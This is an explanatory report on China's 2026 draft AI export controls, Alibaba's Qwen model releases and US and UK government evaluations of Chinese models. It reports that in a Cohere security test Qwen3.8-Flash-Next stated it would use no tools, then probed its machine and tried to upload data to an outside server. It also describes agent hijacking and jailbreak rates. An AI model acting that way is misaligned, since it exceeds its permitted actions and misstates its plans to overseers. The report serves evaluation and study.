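The Opinions came too late to explain the first five releases. Premier Li Qiang had used the phrase "AI Plus" as early as March 2024, in his annual report to the legislature, but only in a single line that did not mention open source. The older documents preceded the releases and may have reassured companies that the government would approve of publishing models, but they can't explain why the wave began when it did, more than seven years after the 2017 plan. Meta had also published a series of flagship models without a comparable US policy.

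No public evidence suggests that Beijing instructed companies to publish their models. If it did, some large developers ignored the instruction. Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed (南风窗, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 2026), and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is also closed. Moonshot kept its models closed for its first two years.

Government money is harder to rule out as an influence. Z.ai raised more than a billion yuan in March 2025 from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou, and it published GLM-4.5 four months later. But there is no evidence that the investors made open release a condition. Public investment also can't account for R1, the DeepSeek model that did most to start the wave of open releases, because Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's early work.

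The chairmen's reading fits the period after R1 better. Xi invited Liang to a meeting with business leaders four weeks after R1 came out. Six months later the State Council made internationally influential open-source projects a national goal, and officials let companies openly release one flagship model after another worldwide. By 2026 Beijing clearly saw advantages in open models, even if companies had begun releasing them on their own.

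Graham Webster instead describes an unresolved balance between development and security. A July 2025 paper on earlier Chinese policy supports this view (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It describes a cycle since 2017 in which Beijing has shifted its emphasis between control and growth, depending on how confident leaders felt about Chinese technology and how well the economy was doing. After DeepSeek's success, these two factors pulled in opposite directions for the first time, because leaders had regained confidence in Chinese technology while the economy was weak. The Carnegie Endowment expected this to make Beijing's next moves harder to predict.

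Beijing's actions in 2026 support Webster's account of how policy developed better than they support a plan that Beijing had from the start. The government hesitated, consulted and tried to keep some control without stopping open releases. A government still weighing development against security would act this way once its models became powerful enough to be dangerous, while one committed to spreading open models would accept some risk and let the releases continue. The evidence is not decisive, because a state that used openness to win foreign users might also become more protective as its models improved.

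### The talks of summer 2026

Work on limits began before most outsiders knew of it. In May 2026 a roundtable of legal scholars made an unofficial proposal to sort AI technology into tiers, with stricter rules for more capable models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to Gradient Flow, closed-door talks between officials and companies began in June. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency took part.

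Reuters reported in July that the authorities had discussed possible restrictions with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. A later Reuters story, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), reported that the talks covered foreign access to China's most advanced models, including ones not yet released. Gradient Flow adds that they included both open and closed models. A ban on foreign access to closed services would have affected outside observers more than anything in the later draft, because it would have stopped them from even sending prompts.

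Officials had at least two concerns. One was the hacking ability of new models, which Anthropic's Mythos had made plain. The other was the loss of Chinese technology through company sales, and 南风窗 emphasizes the case of Manus. The start-up developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the planning agency prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent. The dispute did not involve open weights, so if Manus was an important motive, officials may have been less concerned about people downloading Chinese models than about companies like Meta buying Chinese start-ups.

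On 17 July, a day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the same speech he supported control of the technology, so both sides of the debate over export limits could quote him. Xi also presented a new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. It has 29 founding members, and no major Western democracy has joined.

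Heads of Chinese laboratories said at the time that the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Asia Society thought they might be too confident that this would last. Trivium China, a consultancy, lists competitiveness and security risk among the priorities Beijing was trying to balance. Meanwhile, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing the weights of their flagship models.

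### The draft of 16 October

China controls technology exports through a catalogue with two lists. Companies may not export technology on the prohibited list, and need the Commerce Ministry's permission to export technology on the restricted list. They can export other technology without permission, but must register the contract. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added AI technology for recommending content to users to the catalogue, which gave the Chinese government a say in any sale.

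On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Of these 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, specifically large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern solar power and biomedicine.

The prohibited AI technologies are mostly tied to state secrets or hacking. According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), they include models trained on "core data", a legal category for the information most important to national security. They also include high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code.

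The restricted list matters more for ordinary flagships. 南风窗 reports that a model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A separate condition covers models trained on "important data", the legal category below core data. The thresholds for agents include planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps, systems of at least 60 agents working together, and software that can choose among at least 200 outside tools, each with minimum success rates. Other entries restrict ways of finding software flaws with AI, designs for advanced AI chips, and fast connections between chips in large computing clusters.

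The computing threshold is high compared with what was used for Chinese models whose training details are public. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. DeepSeek would have had to train the model on about 450 trillion word fragments to reach the threshold with the same 37 billion active parameters. The other two conditions are easier to meet. 南风窗 lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 南风窗 places it in the world's top ten.

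Of these four, only ERNIE 5.0 would face the full restriction. The draft exempts technology a company has already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not affect the published versions of the other three. According to 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), companies could get automatic licences for open-source release of new models. The Commerce Ministry says these licences would let companies export almost as soon as they report what they are doing.

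In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry explained that the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A foreign customer who sends prompts to a server receives answers, but the technology stays where it is. The table applies this principle to a model on the restricted list.

| How foreigners would get the model | Treatment under the draft |
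|---|---|
| API, website, app or hosted software | No licence needed |
| Small version running on the user's own device | No licence needed |
| Weights that the developer has already published | No licence needed |
| New weights published as open source | Automatic licence |
| Model installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Unpublished model installed on another company's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
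| Sale of the technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

The Biden administration's abandoned export rule also used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, but left developers free to publish weights. Beijing's draft treats publishing as an export and exempts only what is already public. A company would have to apply for a licence to publish, though this may be a formality if the licence is automatic.

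The Commerce Ministry says the controls are not aimed at any country, but it promises easier terms for certain exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, the trade scholar Cui Fan defends the draft as a way to stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology.

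The draft is much milder than the strictest option discussed that summer. Models would not have to stay in China just because they are the most capable, and companies could keep selling access abroad. In answers carried by CCTV News, the ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said officials had changed some of the technical limits to keep up with the industry and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. Their account comes from *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?"), a 2026 article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster.

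The public could comment until 15 November 2026, and no final list appears to have followed by early December. Since the day of the announcement, a temporary rule has required companies to register on the Commerce Ministry's website before exporting any of the listed technologies. The rule covers selling ownership of the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign owner take control of it, and the ministry can add other kinds of export. It also applies to exports that a company had begun but not finished by 16 October.

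### What a company would have to do

Suppose that a Chinese company has just finished a flagship with 3 trillion parameters and wants to publish the weights.

1. The company checks the prohibited list. If it trained the model on core data, the weights cannot leave China. It must also decide how to classify the model's hacking ability. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code but only restrict technology for finding flaws in software. A general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can help with both kinds of work, and it is unclear on which side of the line such a model would fall.
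2. It checks the restricted list. With 3 trillion parameters, the model is over the limit. A smaller one might still qualify by ranking in the world's top ten, although different tests produce different rankings.
3. It can open its API, website and app to foreign customers immediately, because none of these requires registration or a licence.
4. Before publishing the weights, it registers under the temporary rule. Once the final catalogue is in force, it would apply for an automatic licence instead. The registration form asks who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. These questions suit a sale to a known buyer better than a free download, whose users may be anywhere.
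5. It publishes the weights. They are now public, so the controls no longer apply to them, and a foreign cloud company can host the model without asking Beijing.
6. It repeats the process for its next flagship. The company may not know whether a refined version of a published model counts as new technology or as something already public.

The ordinary procedure is much slower. Under China's regulations on technology exports, the Commerce Ministry has 30 working days to decide on an application, and the exporter may not negotiate in earnest with the foreign party until it approves. After they sign a contract, the ministry has another 15 working days to review it. A company that wanted an American cloud provider to offer its model on launch day would normally need an ordinary licence to hand over the unpublished weights in advance, so it would be simpler to publish them first.

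In 2023, a company that ignored the rules could be fined one to five times its illegal income and possibly face criminal charges, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. A free download produces little direct income to base a fine on, so companies that release free models would probably worry more about prosecution and about staying on good terms with the government.

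### The first releases under the temporary rule

Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered without difficulty and completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. It did not name the models. DeepSeek had released a new version of V4.1-Flash on 17 October, one day after the rule took effect. If this was one of the releases, registration took a day at most, and DeepSeek must have registered the model as a precaution or for a reason other than its size, since its 552 billion parameters are far below the limit. Yuyuan Tantian wanted to reassure readers who feared a ban, so it had reason to choose cases that went smoothly.

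Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because its 2.8 trillion parameters put it clearly above the limit. Moonshot announced the model a week after the rule came into force and published the weights at most 13 days later, compared with 11 days for K3 in July, when there was no rule. There is no public record of whether Moonshot registered. Assuming it would otherwise have taken at least as long as it did with K3, the new requirement added at most about two days.

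The wait for GLM-5.4's weights has been more open-ended, but no public evidence connects it to the export rule.

So far, the limits have hardly changed what a foreign evaluator can obtain. Yuyuan Tantian presents outside testing as an advantage of open weights, since many more institutions can afford to examine a model than to train one. But the draft would give the Chinese government advance notice of major releases and a legal way to delay them. It would also make closed release slightly easier than open release, because a company unsure how officials would classify its model's hacking skills could immediately sell access abroad while keeping the weights in China.

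## Alibaba's Qwen: the most downloaded open models and a closed flagship

On 16 November 2026, a month after Beijing published the draft, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company Alibaba put its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on general sale without publishing its weights. More than half of the flagships it had launched since January 2025 were also closed, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents the release as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Over the same period, Alibaba gave away hundreds of other models, which became the most downloaded open models in the world.

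### Which flagships were open

Alibaba first published Qwen weights in August 2023, for a 7-billion-parameter model, and released a 72-billion-parameter version that November. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed commercial use, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users needed a separate licence. The company kept that limit in 2024 for its largest open models, including Qwen2.5-72B, then switched to Apache 2.0 for the whole Qwen3 series in April 2025.

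Alibaba calls its largest models "Max". It sold a hosted Qwen-Max in 2024, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the current line to January 2025. The table shows the top model of each generation since then.

| Date | Top model | Its weights | Other models with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed | Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Open | Seven smaller Qwen3 models |
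| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed | Qwen3-VL, which reads images |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open | Smaller Qwen3.5 models |
| Between February and August 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed | Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Between February and August 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | None known |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, after one to two weeks | Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
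| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Smaller Qwen4 models promised |

Of the six Max models, Alibaba has opened only Qwen3.8-Max. Some models are harder to classify as open or closed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists Qwen 3.5 Plus as closed in *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*, but it is a hosted version of the open Qwen3.5 model in the table. Epoch AI gave it 147 points on its capability index and an open Alibaba model from the same week 148.

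By the time Qwen3.7-Max came out, Alibaba seemed to be giving up on open flagships. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes a continuing shift from open to closed models and notes that the company had also begun charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code. Alibaba's next release, however, was open.

### What the download figures measure

In August 2026, Hugging Face reported about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models from its site in the first seven months of the year, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Google's models had 418 million and Meta's 227 million.

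Many news reports instead compare the Google and Meta figures with a total of 3 billion for Qwen. That number comes from Alibaba. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), it is cumulative and includes other platforms, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope. Fortune (2026) reported it as the total for the previous six months, and Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, attributed it to Hugging Face. Comparing it with the Google and Meta figures exaggerates a lead that was already large. On Hugging Face's figures, Qwen had about five times as many downloads as Google and nine times as many as Meta, but using the 3 billion figure raises those ratios to seven and thirteen.

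Hugging Face counts downloads by requests for certain files, so its totals don't measure how many people use a model. A server that fetches a model every time it starts adds to the total each time, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines may add only one. People who use Qwen through a hosting service add none.

The totals also reveal little about flagships. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Qwen's page for the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max at one point showed 978 monthly downloads, although that may have been soon after release. The much smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed three million downloads in about two months.

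Derivatives, the modified versions that outsiders publish, are better evidence that people use the models, because someone has to make each one. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. Many of these are probably compressed copies. Alibaba counts more than 300,000.

A foreign government needs only one copy of a model to test it, so popularity makes little difference to formal evaluation. But the more people run a model, the more likely someone is to find a rare fault.

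### Qwen3.8-Max, the one open Max model

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It opened the API on 3 August and promised to release the weights the following week (Quartz, 2026), and they were online by mid-August. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active at a time. At launch it scored 58 on the then-current version of Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 47 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max and 60 for Kimi K3.

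The licence resembles the MIT licence but adds two commercial conditions. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model, the same thresholds Moonshot set for Kimi K2. A company that sells access to the model, or an AI work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue exceeds $50 million in any twelve months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The second condition gives Alibaba a way to charge large commercial users, which earlier reports said it planned to do. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has neither condition.

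The downloadable model can do less than the hosted model Alibaba sells. The hosted model reads images and video, can answer without reasoning first, and has built-in tools, while the downloadable model handles only text and always reasons first. The downloadable model accepts about 262,000 tokens at once, which users can extend to about a million, the hosted model's default. At launch, the hosted model ranked second on a public leaderboard for image tasks, but a foreign evaluator with only the downloadable weights could not test that ability.

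At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would fill 4.8 terabytes. Nvidia published a four-bit version on 27 August (NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026)), which is easier to run because it would need only about 1.2 to 1.4 terabytes. Alibaba has not disclosed the training data. It says it may use conversations from its Qwen Chat service to improve its models, after removing identifying details. However, Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives it no points for disclosing how much each of its products contributes.

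### The upload attempt that Cohere found

Outsiders have examined Qwen models on their own machines for years. In June 2024, Leonard Lin tested Qwen2 for censorship and found that it refused questions far less often in Chinese than in English. Willison (2024) recounts that Qwen2 described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China in one answer and as self-governed since 1949 in another.

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives models the work of a security analyst. One task was to write a rule for detecting malware that a computer downloads to a temporary folder and then runs. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then it listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs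 were installed, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage account in Beijing. The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection.

When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) puts the frequency at fewer than one call in 100,000 across Cohere's tests. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought a leftover was more likely. The content supports their view, because a placeholder string is useless for spying and a model trained on many examples of Alibaba Cloud commands might well reproduce one. Cohere also competes with Alibaba for security-conscious customers. One of its founders, Nick Frosst, drew a broad warning from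 this rare event in one model, saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, 2026).

Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when the story broke (AsiaOne, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). It also did not answer questions from VentureBeat and The Register (Cornelißen, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026), and it seems not to have replied publicly since.

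Such a rare fault is hard to find. If it occurs once in 100,000 calls, a tester who makes 1,000 calls has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance. Open weights make large numbers of calls cheaper for anyone who already owns the hardware. An evaluator using an API could also have found this fault, by running the model's commands on a sealed machine and watching what they do. Open weights matter more for the investigation afterwards, because anyone can still download the model that Cohere tested and study its internal activity as it starts the upload.

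### Why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max

Alibaba appears to have given no public reason for withholding Qwen4-Max's weights. Its launch post did not mention the weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). The explanations below are therefore inferences, some better supported than others.

Revenue is the best-supported explanation for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba sells access to models through its cloud business, and it had opened only one earlier Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, under a licence that restricted competing hosts. It also knew that large companies could run its open models without paying, as Airbnb does. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed prevents other hosts from undercutting Alibaba's price. The model costs $1.50 per million word fragments of input and $4.50 per million of output, down from $2 and $6 for Qwen3.8-Max at launch. But if Alibaba only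 wanted to charge large hosts, it could have used the Qwen3.8-Max licence again. It has published no figures showing whether that licence brought in any money.

There is weaker evidence that Alibaba kept its flagship closed for safety reasons. Stan reports that Alibaba kept training data on finding and fixing software flaws but removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also trained the model to be less likely to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Alibaba was clearly thinking about misuse, but a developer might take similar steps before publishing a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

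The draft export controls may be one reason Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. The model is large enough to need a licence for open release under them, and Alibaba launched it the day after the public comment period ended. But the licence could be granted automatically, and Moonshot had published a larger model eleven days earlier. This explanation is conjecture, since nobody has produced evidence that the controls influenced Alibaba.

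Rivalry can better explain why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max than why it kept Qwen4-Max closed. Before August, Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead in open models while Alibaba kept its best ones closed. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, its first open Max model, within weeks of Moonshot's Kimi K3. By November, Moonshot had published an even stronger model, so the same pressure should have pushed Alibaba to open Qwen4-Max too.

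Alibaba did have more design work to protect by then. Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of the already public Qwen3.5, but Qwen4-Max has three new components. One selects relevant blocks of earlier text so that the model doesn't have to compare everything with everything else. Another divides the main path between layers into four branches. The third, a lookup table for short word sequences, adds 328 billion parameters to the 2.4 trillion in the rest of the model. PyTorchKR notes that two of these resemble published research, including work by DeepSeek, but that Alibaba gave no detailed equations. Without those or the weights, outsiders can't tell whether the methods are the same. Keeping the design from competitors would be a reasonable motive for withholding the weights, but there is no direct evidence for it either, and Alibaba has promised to publish smaller models from the same generation.

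### Whether the weights will follow

Alibaba has not publicly promised to open Qwen4-Max. In its launch post, it said only that smaller models, made with the same generation of training techniques, would be open source. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* specifies that these will be small and medium-sized models, released one after another. Alibaba has not announced exact sizes or dates, and Hugging Face had no Qwen4 weights on 17 November.

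Even if a developer promised to open a model, it might not follow through. In February 2025 the Qwen team said it would soon publish Qwen2.5-Max under Apache 2.0. Alibaba describes Qwen3.8-Max as the first open model of the Max class, which means Qwen2.5-Max was never opened. Meta, whose top model is also closed, did keep its promise to open a version of Muse Spark.

### What foreign evaluators can do with Qwen4-Max

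TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max became generally available through QwenCloud after a five-day preview. Foreign evaluators can therefore send it text, images and video, and test it on long tasks with tools. In this respect, it is easier to examine than the text-only download of Qwen3.8-Max. It is also cheap, averaging $1.67 per task on Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office work.

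Independent testing is worthwhile because developers report different scores for the same model. Alibaba reports a score of 59.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Moonshot reports 66.4. The two companies probably ran the test under different conditions, but the gap is large enough to change a ranking. Alibaba reports that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on the same test and led the models it was compared with on 4 of 16 benchmarks.

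Outsiders can't check some of Alibaba's claims through the API. For example, Alibaba reports that the base model, before refinement, predicts text 5% to 13% more efficiently than its predecessor in four subject areas. Outsiders would need the base model to repeat that measurement. They also can't fine-tune Qwen4-Max privately or test it without showing Alibaba their questions.

The open Qwen3.8-Max is a poor substitute for Qwen4-Max, though it is only three months older. Alibaba reported scores of 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max and 75.7 for Qwen4-Max on the coding test DeepSWE 1.1, so an evaluator who used the older model as a stand-in would have underestimated the newer one by about 19 points. The smaller Qwen4 models should show how the new components work, but their scores may be a poor guide to Qwen4-Max's, as Muse Glimmer's were to those of the larger Muse Spark.

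## What American and British government tests learned from Chinese models

Foreign governments will find Qwen4-Max harder to examine than most of the Chinese models they have tested, because they could download nearly all of those. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published six assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The weights of every model except Kimi K3 were already public.

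| Published | Tester | Models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American model on almost every test |
| 12 December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | The best Chinese model yet, but weaker than GPT-5 at software and hacking tasks |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| Mid-July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability |
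| 17 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model 6 months older |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Far behind the leading American models in hacking ability |

### The first two tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It published its first results on Chinese models ten weeks after Trump requested them in his AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises them. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built privately with universities and other agencies. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1.

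CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could misuse the models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while it works, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

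In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Moonshot's K2. Its scores, in per cent, show a pattern that recurred in later tests.

| Test | What it measures | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 93.1 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
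| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 84.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |

K2 Thinking came close to GPT-5 in general knowledge and science. In mathematics it was slightly ahead on one test and well behind on the other. It also trailed on tasks that require many steps and software tools, with the largest gap in hacking. Even gpt-oss beat it on Cybench, a hacking test, with a score of 49.5%.

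CAISI also measured how often K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. About 26% did in Chinese and 7% in English, so an evaluator who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table gives CAISI's scores in per cent; those for GLM-5.2 come from its July assessment.

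| Test | What it measures | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 32 | 39 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74 | 75 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 42 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 74 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
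| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | Not given | Not given | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 97 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics | 96 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | 96 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

The questions in a held-out benchmark are not public, so developers can't train on them. PortBench is CAISI's own benchmark. An outside foundation runs ARC-AGI-2, and a few third parties may have seen its semi-private questions.

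To combine scores from such different tests, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and only the difference between them matters:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. For V4 Pro, the table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and each of five subject areas had equal weight.

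CAISI then converts the abilities to a points scale like the one for chess ratings. A 200-point lead triples a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure). In later assessments, CAISI describes the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which is nearly the same because two triplings make a ninefold increase.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3^2.3, or about 12, on the first description of the scale, and by 10^1.15, or about 14, on the second. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's would be 12 or 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. GPT-5.5 would solve about 60% of tasks that V4 Pro solves one time in ten. The two models would look almost equal on tasks that V4 Pro solves nine times in ten, because GPT-5.5 would solve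 those about 99% of the time.

CAISI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly eight months. It plots each country's frontier models by release date, counting a model as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. It then fits one straight line to the American models and another to the Chinese ones. The gap is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is how much earlier American developers reached a given level of capability.

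V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight months before GPT-5.5, or about 57 points a month, so 28 points equals only about half a month of progress. The choice of tests matters far more, since DeepSeek's selection put V4 Pro two months behind and CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI had fixed its overall list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 Pro look worst.

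A single ability score also doesn't show how much a model's performance varies by subject. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored little more than half as high on abstract puzzles. The lag would shrink if the score gave more weight to mathematics and grow if it gave more to puzzles or hacking.

### GLM-5.2 and a shorter lag

CAISI finished testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after its release, and NIST (2026) published the results on 17 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a six-month lag.

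However, CAISI had changed its tests, so China may not have gained two months on the United States between April and June. The assessment of GLM-5.2 lists no abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and adds ExploitBench, a hacking test. On PortBench, the only held-out test of ability that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than V4 Pro, though the difference was within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 improved most clearly in hacking exercises, but CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score there from a subset of the tasks.

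Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

GLM-5.2 was better protected against hijacking than earlier Chinese models. None of 31 publicly available attacks worked on it, but attacks that CAISI's software developed for each model succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten requests to develop an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

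### What the weights made possible

For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's and Z.ai's weights from Hugging Face and ran the models on cloud servers it controlled, so it needed no help from either company and sent no prompts to their APIs. The American models were closed, so CAISI used them through cloud services. For the tests of ability, it used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without the public versions' safeguards.

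CAISI ran the models itself, so DeepSeek and Z.ai could not record the PortBench tasks, and the benchmark stayed held-out. CAISI could also be sure that it was testing the published model, not a different version or one with a filter added.

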